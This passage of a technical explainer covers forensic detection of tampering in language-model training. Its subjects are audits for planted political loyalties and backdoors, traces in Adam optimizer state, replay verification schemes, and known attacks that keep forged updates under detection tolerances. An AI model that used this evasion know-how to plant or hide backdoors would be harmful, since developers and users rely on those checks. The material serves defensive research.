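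Auditors questioned models that were loyal to a politician, using five fixed techniques such as asking directly or starting the model's answer for it. When the auditors didn't know who the politician was, they detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they did know the politician, the most successful technique on any model detected the loyalty in 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent also failed to distinguish the loyal models from normal ones unless it knew both the politician and the trigger.

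With full knowledge, the agent drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so an auditor could easily flag a model that had never been trained to be loyal.

Searching the training data was more productive. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each of several training mixtures. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three did. The counts are small, but a single correct hit could be enough to start an investigation. After a clean-up, this method works only if a copy of the poisoned data survives.

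Lamerton and Roger didn't try methods that examine a model's weights or internal activity, but they suggest such methods may work better. They cite earlier work in which simple classifiers of internal activity detected some backdoors.

### Finding out when and how a behaviour entered

An audit can show that a model has a secret loyalty, but not whether the loyalty came from the 200 altered steps. The model might have learned it from a poisoned web page in the approved data, or during later fine-tuning. Investigators need earlier checkpoints to narrow down the source.

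The easiest comparison is between the released model and the last checkpoint of the run that supposedly produced it. Unless the company made authorised changes in between, the weights should be identical apart from rounding or a change of file format. An unexplained difference means someone altered or replaced the model after training. If the difference affects only a few layers, a direct edit is more likely than ordinary training, which changes nearly all the weights.

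Fine-tuning can also leave a recognisable difference in the weights. Lamerton and Roger trained their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. In their setup, each correction combines at most 16 independent patterns, whereas a full matrix could have thousands. An investigator with the original model could subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's and see this limit immediately, although the questioning techniques found nothing. Comparing the two models' answers would be much less useful, because their predictions on ordinary conversations were almost the same.

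Subtraction can't separate the altered steps in the example from the ordinary ones around them. But once an audit has identified a suspicious behaviour, investigators can test for it at each checkpoint. If it is missing at step 40,000 and present at step 41,000, the model probably acquired it in between. With 100 checkpoints, repeatedly halving the range would find the change in about seven tests, as long as the behaviour stays once it appears. Backdoors can fade, as they did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so it is safer to test every checkpoint.

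A checkpoint from pretraining doesn't behave like a finished assistant. It may continue a question with more questions instead of answering, so a planted behaviour might not show up even if the model has learned it. Investigators could give every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning on trusted data before testing it. They should include the checkpoint from step 40,000 to check whether the fine-tuning itself produces the behaviour.

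Even a clear result would show only that something in those 1,000 steps caused the behaviour. The company could then retrain from step 40,000 on the approved data and see whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the approved data or the code may be the cause; otherwise, the most likely cause is the altered file.

### Undetectable backdoors

No audit can guarantee that a model is clean. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain problems would take an unrealistic amount of computation to solve.

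One result shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless slight changes to the input contain a valid signature. Investigators who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If they have the weights and the code, they might find the part of the model that checks signatures.

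The other result holds even if investigators have the architecture, weights and training data. It covers specific learning methods that transform each input using random values and then learn from the transformed version. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm but tampers with the random values, which still look random to anyone without the secret key.

This proof doesn't cover the usual way of training language models, which adjusts nearly all the weights. It also concerns backdoors created by manipulating randomness, while the backdoor in the 200-step example would come from altered text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes that distinction in its title. Investigators might therefore still detect a backdoor in a poisoned language model, but a clean audit can't rule out every backdoor.

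The attack on the random values requires the attacker to control them. If the company can prove that the values came from a source nobody could influence, it can rule out this attack without evidence from the weights.

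## Optimizer state and gradient records

The checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 41,000 hold the weights and the optimizer state, which is a short record of recent gradients. An altered step leaves a trace in the optimizer state, but the trace can fade within a few hundred steps.

No published work appears to test whether optimizer state can expose tampering. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) verifies training by comparing gradients but excludes attacks on the optimizer state itself. Investigators therefore have to work out from the optimizer's formulas what the state could show, without measured error rates.

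### Adam's fading memory

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an update rule that keeps two running averages for each weight:

m(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

Here g(t) is the weight's gradient at step t, so m averages the gradients and v averages their squares. Both start at zero. The optimizer then changes the weight θ:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε)

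Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mean that Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for their starting at zero. By step 40,000 this correction makes no practical difference.

Each new step multiplies an old gradient's contribution by β, so the contribution halves every ln(½)/ln(β) steps. For m, with the usual β₁ of 0.9, that is about 7 steps. For v, Kingma and Ba suggested a β₂ of 0.999, which gives about 693 steps, but *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of language models often use 0.95 to 0.98, which gives about 14 to 34 steps.

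Suppose one weight's gradient is normally about 1 in size, so v is also about 1. If the gradient is 100 times its usual size at a single step and isn't clipped, its square is 10,000 and v rises by about (1 − β₂) × 10,000.

| | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.98 | β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of the trace | 14 steps | 34 steps | 693 steps |
| Rise in v, in multiples of its normal level | 500 | 200 | 10 |
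| Steps until the trace is below a tenth of the normal level | 166 | 376 | 4,600 |
| v after 500 more steps | Normal | 1% above normal | 7 times normal |

If this happened at step 40,500, the last altered step in the example, the next checkpoint would come 500 steps later. With β₂ at 0.999, the trace would be obvious in that checkpoint and would stay above a tenth of the normal level until the checkpoint at step 45,000. With β₂ at 0.95, the trace would be gone by the next checkpoint, and a spike at a random step would have only about a 17% chance of leaving a trace above a tenth of the normal level there. Checkpoints every 100 steps, as in OPEN-1B, would always show it. These figures slightly overstate the chance of detection, because random gradients alone make v vary by about 20% when β₂ is 0.95.

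The trace in m falls below 0.1 after 44 steps. This roughly agrees with a simulation in *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where a spike affected m for about 50 steps and v for more than 200.

#### Clipping and innocent spikes

Training code often clips gradients, scaling down the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds a limit. The optimizer then updates m and v using only the clipped gradient. Suppose a bad batch makes every gradient 100 times larger than usual, and clipping cuts them to twice the usual size. With a β₂ of 0.95, v rises by only 15%, and after eight more steps it is less than 10% above its usual value. With a β₂ of 0.999, v rises by 0.3%, which is too small to notice in a single weight.

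Clipping does much less to a spike in one weight's gradient. In a model with a billion weights, each with a gradient of about 1, the gradient norm is √1,000,000,000, or about 31,623. Raising one of those gradients to 100 increases the norm by 0.0005%, so the spike may not trigger clipping.

Large gradient spikes can occur in ordinary training, so a spike alone isn't suspicious. Huang and colleagues monitored the first 1,000 training steps of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They found spikes up to 1,000 times the typical gradient, in every type of layer. Training on a cleaner dataset produced fewer spikes but still some. Investigators would need a better reason to suspect a step, such as a storage log entry showing that the run read an unapproved file at that time.

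#### Settings that change how long the trace lasts

The half-life can be much longer than in the table. Marek and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on one sequence per step with β₂ raised to 0.9999, which gives a half-life of about 6,900 steps. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds values from 0.99 to 0.9995 helpful for long runs. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), β₂ rises towards 1 during training, so later gradients fade more slowly than early ones.

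Investigators should take β₁, β₂ and the learning rate from the checkpoint, where PyTorch saves them with the optimizer state, because an attacker may have restored the configuration file. If someone changed the learning rate temporarily, a checkpoint from that period could still contain the altered value.

Other optimizers keep less state than Adam. Adafactor replaces v with row and column sums for each weight matrix, and its basic form has no m. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it stores 8,192 numbers where Adam stores about 33.6 million. Each sum mixes any trace in one weight with those of the other weights in the same row or column. Plain gradient descent has no optimizer state to examine.

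### Consistency checks on saved states

Several checks follow from Adam's formulas. They are derivations, not tested forensic methods.

The easiest check uses the optimizer's step count, which PyTorch saves with the optimizer's running averages. If the checkpoint from training step 41,000 has an optimizer step count of 700, someone started a fresh optimizer at step 40,300.

#### States one step apart

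With the states before and after a single step, investigators can rearrange the formulas to recover the gradient:

g(t) = (m(t) − β₁ m(t−1)) / (1 − β₁)

g(t)² = (v(t) − β₂ v(t−1)) / (1 − β₂)

The changes in m, the running average of the gradient, and v, the running average of its square, must be consistent with the same gradient. Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.95, and m goes from 0.20 to 0.28 in one step. The gradient was then (0.28 − 0.9 × 0.20)/0.1, or 1. If v was 1.20 before the step, it must now be 0.95 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 1², or 1.19. If it differs by more than rounding error, someone edited a state or the two states aren't one step apart. The new averages also determine how far the weight should have moved, so comparing that with its actual change can catch edits to the weights too.

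Few companies will have such a pair, because the optimizer state is twice as large as the weights and saving it at every step is impractical.

#### States many steps apart

Squares are never negative, so v can't shrink faster than its own decay. After k steps,

v(t+k) ≥ β₂ᵏ v(t)

With β₂ at 0.999, v must keep at least 90% of its value over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. If v falls below these minimums, the saved states don't come from one uninterrupted run with those settings. With β₂ at 0.95, the minimum is 0.6% after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000, so the check is useless for the checkpoints in the example.

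#### A limit within one state

Investigators can also test a single checkpoint. A large m requires large recent gradients, and these would have raised v as well. If both averages started at zero and β₂ is larger than β₁²,

m² ≤ C v, where C = β₂(1 − β₁)² / ((1 − β₂)(β₂ − β₁²))

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) uses this limit in a proof about what Adam learns. To derive it, write m as a sum over past gradients and split each term in two:

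m = (1 − β₁) Σᵢ (β₁/√β₂)ⁱ × (√β₂)ⁱ g(t−i)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the left-hand factors sum to at most β₂/(β₂ − β₁²), and those of the right-hand factors sum to v/(1 − β₂). Multiplying these two quantities together and then by (1 − β₁)² gives C v.

With β₁ at 0.9, C is about 1.36 when β₂ is 0.95 and 52.9 when β₂ is 0.999. Setting v to zero while leaving m alone breaks the limit, but setting m to zero while leaving v alone does not. A violation also soon disappears if training continues, because the old m shrinks by 10% per step.

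The limit also restricts how far the weights can move. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) states that with a β₂ of 0.95, an update is at most 1.16 times the learning rate, apart from any separate weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights). At a learning rate of 0.0001, these updates can move a weight by at most about 0.12 in 1,000 steps. A larger movement would suggest a direct edit, but a careful attacker could easily keep an edit below this limit.

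#### Comparing the state with the metrics log

If the metrics log includes the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at each step, investigators can compare it with the checkpoints. Let V be the sum of v over all weights and n the norm after clipping. Adding up Adam's formula for v over all the weights gives

V(t) = β₂ V(t−1) + (1 − β₂) n(t)²

Investigators can predict V at step 41,000 from V at step 40,000 and the logged norms. Suppose the norm is normally 0.5 but was 0.6 during the 200 altered steps, and the attacker changed those log entries to 0.5. With β₂ at 0.999, the predicted V is 0.250, but V in the checkpoint is 0.262. This 5% gap is far larger than ordinary rounding should produce. With β₂ at 0.95, the checkpoint would show no difference, because V depends almost entirely on the last hundred steps or so.

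#### Rare tokens

Optimizer state might even reveal something about the missing file's contents. A language model has a row of input weights for each token. If a token doesn't appear in a batch, the gradient for its row is normally zero, and the row's m and v decay. Suppose the approved data for steps 40,001 to 41,000 never contains a rare token. The v for that token's row should then fall to β₂¹⁰⁰⁰ times its old value, apart from rounding. A higher value means the run trained on text containing that token.

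If the token appeared in only one batch, j steps before the checkpoint, and the older contributions are negligible, then

m²/v = ((1 − β₁)² / (1 − β₂)) × (β₁²/β₂)ʲ

The only unknown here is j, so investigators can work out when the run processed the token. But at 4 million tokens per step, very few tokens would be rare enough for this to work, and a backdoor's trigger may consist entirely of common ones. The check also fails for models that use the same weights for input and output, because every token then gets a gradient at every step.

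#### How to interpret the results

A violation can show an edit, a reset or a gap, but not who caused it or why. Resets often have innocent explanations. Huang and colleagues reset both averages at regular intervals to clear the effects of spikes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without its averages as a common workflow.

The same paper's results suggest that a model's later performance is not a reliable way to detect an edit. Its experiments changed a model's weights without changing its behaviour, then continued training. The final perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 23.96 whether the old averages were left in place or adjusted to match the edit, compared with 23.91 for the unedited control. An edit that changes the model's behaviour might have a larger effect.

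Passing these checks is weak evidence that no tampering occurred. In the 200-step example, the ordinary training code processed the altered file, so the saved states would match Adam's formulas. The comparison with the metrics log would also pass, unless someone had falsified the log. Only the check on rare tokens compares the state with the approved data, and it would detect the altered file only if the file contained such a token.

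### Compression can blur the evidence

Companies have good reason to compress optimizer state, since it takes up most of a checkpoint. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested compression on a million weights from a small language model. Ordinary 8-bit storage reduced Adam's running averages to 27% of their original size. But for 2,469 of the weights, it changed the next update by more than 1% of the learning rate, and the largest change was 13% of the learning rate.

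Their own method compresses the two averages for each weight, then checks whether the next update would stay within 1% of the learning rate for any gradient the clipping limit allows. If not, it stores the exact values. This reduced the averages to 28% of their original size, and 5,324 weights needed exact storage. In tests on complete checkpoints from two models, every first update after a restore stayed within the 1% limit.

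This guarantee suits someone who wants to resume training, but it protects only the next update, and an investigator may need the stored averages themselves. Recovering g² from v with a β₂ of 0.999 means dividing a small difference by 0.001, which multiplies any rounding error by 1,000. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can be off by about 0.4%. With that error in both states, the recovered value could be wrong by nearly eight times the normal squared gradient. Recovering the gradient from m multiplies errors by only 10, so it should work much better.

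Compression can also erase faint traces. The 8-bit format that Zhang and colleagues use for m divides the weights into blocks of 256 and rounds a value of m to zero if it is below about 1/250 of the largest in its block. A faint trace in one weight would disappear if another weight in its block had a much larger m. Investigators should find out how the company stored the state before treating a small violation as evidence of tampering.

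### What different gradient records preserve

A company could avoid much of this difficulty by recording gradients during training. It could store either the complete gradients, which take up as much space as the model at every step, or summaries of them.

| Record of one step | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | The size and direction of the change for every weight | The text that produced it |
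| Sketch | Approximate sizes, and how similar two gradients are | The values for individual weights |
| Norm of each layer | Which layers had unusually large or small gradients | Direction, and most changes to single weights |
| Overall norm | The total size | Direction and location |

If the full gradients were saved, investigators who have found a bad output could calculate which training steps pushed the model towards it. Jia and colleagues did this with participants' updates in federated learning. Investigators could trace the output to steps 40,301 to 40,500, for example, even if nobody had a copy of the altered file.

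A sketch of a gradient is a much shorter list of numbers, each a random combination of all the gradient's values. If the same random combinations are used at every step, two sketches are roughly as similar as the gradients they came from. With 10,000 numbers, the typical error in the measured similarity is about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is accurate enough to identify two very similar gradients, but not to detect a weak similarity of 0.001. The company should keep the random combinations secret, since an attacker who knew them could change the gradient in ways that don't affect the sketch.

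Gradient norms are easy to record but also easy to misread. Reversing the sign of every gradient would make the model learn the opposite of what it should, but the norm at that step would stay the same. Adam's v would also stay the same because it uses squared gradients, while m would change. The overall norm can also obscure a change in one layer. If a layer normally contributes 1% of the squared norm and its gradients double, the overall norm rises by only 1.5%, while a separate norm for that layer would double. Su and colleagues compare percentiles of gradient differences partly because a single norm can hide changes to a few weights.

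### SciCheck's tests of gradient statistics

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well such summaries detect tampering. Seven of SciCheck's 13 general statistics measure the progress of training, such as the loss, the gradient norm and how far the weights moved. The other six measure the spread of the gradients, including the share that are positive and how extreme the outliers are. The statistics for individual layers are the gradient norms of those layers.

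A verifier trains a reference model with the same settings to learn what statistics honest training produces. SciCheck compares the submitted run with this reference, then reruns ten randomly chosen 50-step segments from saved checkpoints.

The researchers tried this on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of digits. The main experiment had 1,620 honest and tampered runs. The attacks flipped the signs of some gradients, corrupted some training examples, or skipped some of the training and invented the missing records. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradients, examples or steps.

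#### Error rates

The complete system caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted examples. It missed 31–47% of the invented runs when 10% of the steps were fake, 2–4% when 30% were, and none when 50% were. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest cat-and-dog runs and none of the honest runs of the other two networks.

Rerunning segments accounted for nearly all of the system's performance. On two networks it did as well alone as the complete system, and on the third it did slightly better. The statistical part was much less reliable alone, with F1 scores of 0.43 to 0.61 across the three networks after the researchers tuned the thresholds. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. The tuning aimed to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but the average rejection rate for new honest runs was between 5.2% and 9.6%.

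The most useful statistic was the effective signal, which measures how consistently the gradients point in one direction:

effective signal = (average gradient)² / (average squared gradient)

Flipping the signs of a random share s of the gradients leaves their squares unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by about 1 − 2s. The effective signal so falls to (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, which is 64% when s is 10% and 16% when s is 30%. SciCheck rejects a run if its average effective signal is below 40% of the reference. This check alone caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. With 10% flipped, it caught 29% of the cat-and-dog runs and none of the others.

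#### Applying the statistics to the 200 steps

All of these attacks affected a large part of the run, whereas the 200 altered steps are only 0.2% of their run. Even if the effective signal fell to zero during those steps, the average for the whole run would fall by only about 0.2%. SciCheck's anomaly detector wouldn't help either, because it marks 2–4% of the steps in honest runs as unusual, and another 0.2% wouldn't stand out. Rerunning ten random segments would have about a 2% chance of including any of the altered steps.

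Investigators who already suspect those steps can do better by comparing the gradient statistics from those steps with those from the steps immediately before and after. Nobody has measured how often this would work. Altered text that resembles the approved text may produce ordinary gradient statistics, and an attacker who controls the training code can log statistics from a separate, untampered run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest recomputing the statistics when rerunning a segment and comparing them with the submitted ones, which could expose such a substitution.

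## Re-running part of the training to check it

In a replay, investigators train a stretch of the run again from a saved checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This takes much more computation than inspecting saved states, but it tests the whole training transcript at once. If the run used different data, code or settings from those in the company's records, the result should differ from that next checkpoint.

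In the 200-step example, investigators would replay steps 40,001 to 41,000:

1. Load the weights and the optimizer state from the checkpoint at step 40,000.
2. Restore the learning-rate schedule, the random generators and the position in the data.
3. Install the recorded software on machines the suspect can't access.
4. Train for 1,000 steps on the approved batches, in the recorded order.
5. Compare the new weights with those in the checkpoint at step 41,000.

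Even an honest run may fail the comparison if any of the saved state is missing. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, therefore includes the full state in its checkpoints.

At 12 seconds per step, the replay would take three hours and 20 minutes on the original cluster, or 1% of the run.

Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch with a normalised reproduction error:

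error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint where the replay starts, Wᵢ is the next recorded checkpoint, and Ŵᵢ is the replay's version of it. The top line is the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ. The bottom line is the average distance that the original run and the replay moved from the starting point. Dividing by it accounts for how far the weights moved, since a gap of 2 units is large if they moved 5 units and small if they moved 500. An error of 0 means a perfect match, and an error of about 1.4 means that the two runs went equally far in unrelated directions. A stretch passes if the error is below a tolerance, ε.

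Suppose again that each step moves the weights by one unit in an unrelated direction. The replay swaps 200 altered steps for 200 approved ones, so the two versions end up √400, or 20 units, apart after each has moved 31.6 units. The error is 20/31.6, or 0.63, which would be easy to notice. If the attacker changed only 1% of the examples in those batches, each altered step differs from the approved one by about 0.14 units, and the error falls to about 0.06. Whether investigators would notice that depends on how closely an honest replay matches.

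### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. After rounding to 16 bits, the sum is 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

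A GPU splits each large sum among many small processors. GPU types differ in how many processors they have and how they divide the work, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which the numbers are added. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models every time when they kept the seed, software version and GPU type the same, but different models when they changed only the GPU type.

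The differences between a replay and the original run are tiny at first, but they grow because each one slightly changes the next gradient. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured this error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. For a small image classifier, the error was 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time and 0.955 when they replayed the entire run of 78,000 steps. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. With a larger classifier, the settings didn't reduce the error at all.

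Investigators therefore have to replay short stretches and accept small mismatches. To choose the tolerance, they can replay a stretch they don't suspect several times and see how much the results vary. But they will miss any tampering whose effect is smaller than the tolerance, such as the 1% change above if the tolerance is 0.1.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

Jia and colleagues designed a scheme to let a developer prove that they had trained a model, for instance after someone stole it. The developer keeps regular checkpoints, the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. To save computation, a verifier replays only some of the intervals between checkpoints. It picks those with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since a forged history would probably contain unusually large jumps.

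*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a forger could beat this scheme. Another team had already published an attack whose invented checkpoints stayed within the tolerance, but a verifier could stop it by requiring shorter intervals. The new attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation of the earlier one. They exploited two weaknesses. The scheme used one tolerance for the whole run although the numerical noise varies, so the tolerance was too loose in places. Also, a verifier who always checks the largest changes effectively lets the forger choose which intervals to check.

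A tolerance that depends on the size of the update did better. If g is the recorded update and g′ the replayed one, the rule is

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This rule keeps the two updates less than 60 degrees apart, so the replayed update has to roughly match the recorded one in direction as well as size. It stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues couldn't prove it was the best possible rule. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed this problem as unsolved two years later.

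These forgers start with a finished model and have to invent a history for it. In the 200-step example, the checkpoints are genuine and only the account of the data is false, so investigators can worry less about invented checkpoints. They still have to worry that the tolerance is too loose, or that the suspect can predict which intervals they will replay.

### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues got rid of the tolerance. In their method, the original run calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU would round it up and another down. The original run logs which way it rounded these values, and the replay rounds them the same way.

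Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with a 23-million-parameter image classifier and the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Every replay matched the original exactly, and needed the log for only about 20 to 25 values per step. The original run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the replay 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the log would still take up about two terabytes, for a model that is very small by today's standards. They left training spread across many machines to future work.

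With exact replay, investigators can compare hashes instead of weights. If the company had kept a hash of the weights after every step, investigators could replay from step 40,000 and look for the first hash that doesn't match, which would be the one for step 40,301. If they have already replayed a long stretch, they can find the first mismatch by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 steps.

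Some developers now train deterministically, so repeating a run on the same kind of hardware gives identical weights. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow training by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method makes one of the slow parts, the backward pass of the attention layers, up to 1.28 times as fast. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues went further with OPEN-1B, which lets outsiders replay any training step exactly on a single ordinary machine, even with different hardware from the original.

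For runs like these, a single mismatched bit means that something differed from the record. The 1% change that goes undetected at a tolerance of 0.1 would be as obvious as a completely different file.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace replay, but they are far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needs 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier on 16 images, while their own method took six seconds.

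### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues designed OVIG to allow for differences between honest replays and to measure those differences better. The system is for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves the trained weights at regular intervals and submits hashes of them before learning which intervals a committee will replay.

After replaying an interval, the committee has two versions of its last checkpoint. It runs the same batch through both, calculates the two gradients and takes the difference for each weight. If the weights differ by δ, the gradients differ by approximately

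g(W + δ) − g(W) ≈ H δ

where H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A weight difference therefore counts for more in directions where the loss curves sharply. The committee then sorts the differences and compares 23 percentiles with a boundary, once for the absolute differences and once for the relative ones.

To set the boundary, Su and colleagues ran honest replays on ten types of GPU, including one from AMD. They used language, image-classification and image-generation models.

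#### False rejections

With a boundary based on the first 100 steps, the system wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. The researchers then tripled the boundary for practical use and tested it on training runs with different settings. The highest false rejection rate was 1.1%, when they calibrated the boundary on a dataset of mathematics problems and applied it to a dataset of general instructions. Changing the GPU caused no false rejections.

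#### Five kinds of attack

Four of the attacks were fairly crude. The provider skipped one-tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated in lower precision than agreed, or altered the input data (by one token in the language models). For each attack, the researchers tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals. OVIG rejected all 200 and none of the 800 honest ones, for interval lengths from one to 4,000 steps. With one-step intervals, the typical gradient difference was about 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary. It isn't clear how well these results would apply to 200 altered steps followed by 500 clean ones.

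In the fifth attack, the provider knew the boundary and manipulated the model as strongly as possible without crossing it. It was trying to change 100 predictions that the model had only narrowly got right. With no checks, the attack changed 86% of them in the language model Qwen3-4B and all of them in two classifiers, but under OVIG it changed none.

The researchers also tested the same attacker against other checks. The attacker had an 86% success rate on Qwen3-4B under the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues, the same as with no check. Comparing weights, as Proof-of-Learning does, worked for that model with very short intervals but not with long ones.

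| Check | Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| Weight distance | BERT (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Weight distance | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the attacker's success rates for each interval length. They are discouraging for anyone who has checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and plans to compare only the weights.

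Another test shows why checking the finished model's scores isn't enough. The researchers chose ten predictions and manipulated 100 steps for each during a run of 10,000 steps, without trying to stay within the boundary. All ten manipulations succeeded, but the image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and Qwen3-4B's rose by 0.024 percentage points.

#### Cost and exclusions

Su and colleagues estimated the added computation for a run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000. With a committee of five replaying 25 of the 500 intervals, the whole system added 14.3%, not counting the one-off calibration of the boundary.

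Storage came to 46.48 gibibytes, or 1,996 times less than saving every step. The practical saving is smaller, because few companies save every step. The estimate is also for training only 24.9 million of the model's weights with plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. Adam's two running averages would roughly triple the size of each checkpoint.

OVIG covers only "gradient-visible" deviations, which change the gradient enough to cross the boundary. A backdoor that barely affects the loss on ordinary text might not cross it. OVIG also does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, and it needs an honest majority on the committee and an honestly calibrated boundary. Su and colleagues warn that the boundary may stop working after a substantial change to the model, the training method or the hardware.

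The system also assumes that everyone agrees on the correct data and settings before training starts. An insider who can rewrite the company's record of what it approved can violate that assumption.

### Checking each step as it happens

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a training step before the next one begins. In its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the trainer reports the new weights and the batch that supposedly produced them. An auditor starts from the weights from before the step, recalculates only the last layer or last few layers, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's version.

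This shortcut loses no accuracy for a single step, because the last layer's gradient depends on the earlier layers' weights from before that step, which the auditor has. Over several steps the earlier layers should change too, but the auditor's copy keeps them frozen. The test was indeed less sensitive when the researchers used it on up to four steps at once.

They tried it on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacks taught the models to refuse legitimate requests or to answer harmful ones. For three of the models, the last layer's distance rose noticeably when 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2-1B it rose only at 50%, but measuring a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. Checking took as little as a third of the training time. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times as large as for one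 poisoned step.

These results are ratios of distances, so they don't show how often the auditor would miss an attack or accuse an honest trainer. A poisoning rate of 10% is also far higher than Souly and colleagues needed. The method requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware, and it doesn't suit LoRA, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged.

In the 200-step example, an auditor with a separate copy of the approved data might have caught the switch at step 40,301. Two months later, the auditor can't use this method because the company didn't save the weights before and after each step.

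### Choosing what to replay

Few companies can afford to replay everything. Suppose that investigators replay 25 of a run's 500 intervals, chosen at random, and that replay always exposes an altered interval. If the attacker altered one interval, the chance of finding it is 25/500, or 5%. If the attacker altered five, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (475/500 × 474/499 × 473/498 × 472/497 × 471/496) ≈ 23%

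To have a 95% chance, investigators would have to replay about 225 intervals in the second case and 475 in the first.

A low chance of detection can still deter an outside provider. OVIG requires the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. The researchers estimated that a deposit of about $493 was enough when the committee checked 5% of the intervals, and about $2,436 when it checked 1%. The deposit doesn't deter an employee with access to the training cluster, who doesn't pay one.

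Checking every interval creates a different problem, which is false alarms. At a false rejection rate of 1.1%, the check would flag five or six of 500 honest intervals, so a single altered interval would be one of six or seven flagged intervals.

Investigators do much better when they have a reason to replay a particular interval. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying those with unusually large weight changes. In the 200-step example, the storage and metrics logs together already point to steps 40,301 to 40,500, so investigators need to replay only one interval out of 100 and can use the computation they save to run controls. The table shows what they might find, with invented numbers.

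| Steps replayed | Data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 39,001–40,000 | Approved | 0.02 |
| 40,001–41,000 | Approved | 0.63 |
| 40,001–41,000 | Approved, with a recovered file for steps 40,301–40,500 | 0.02 |
| 41,001–42,000 | Approved | 0.02 |

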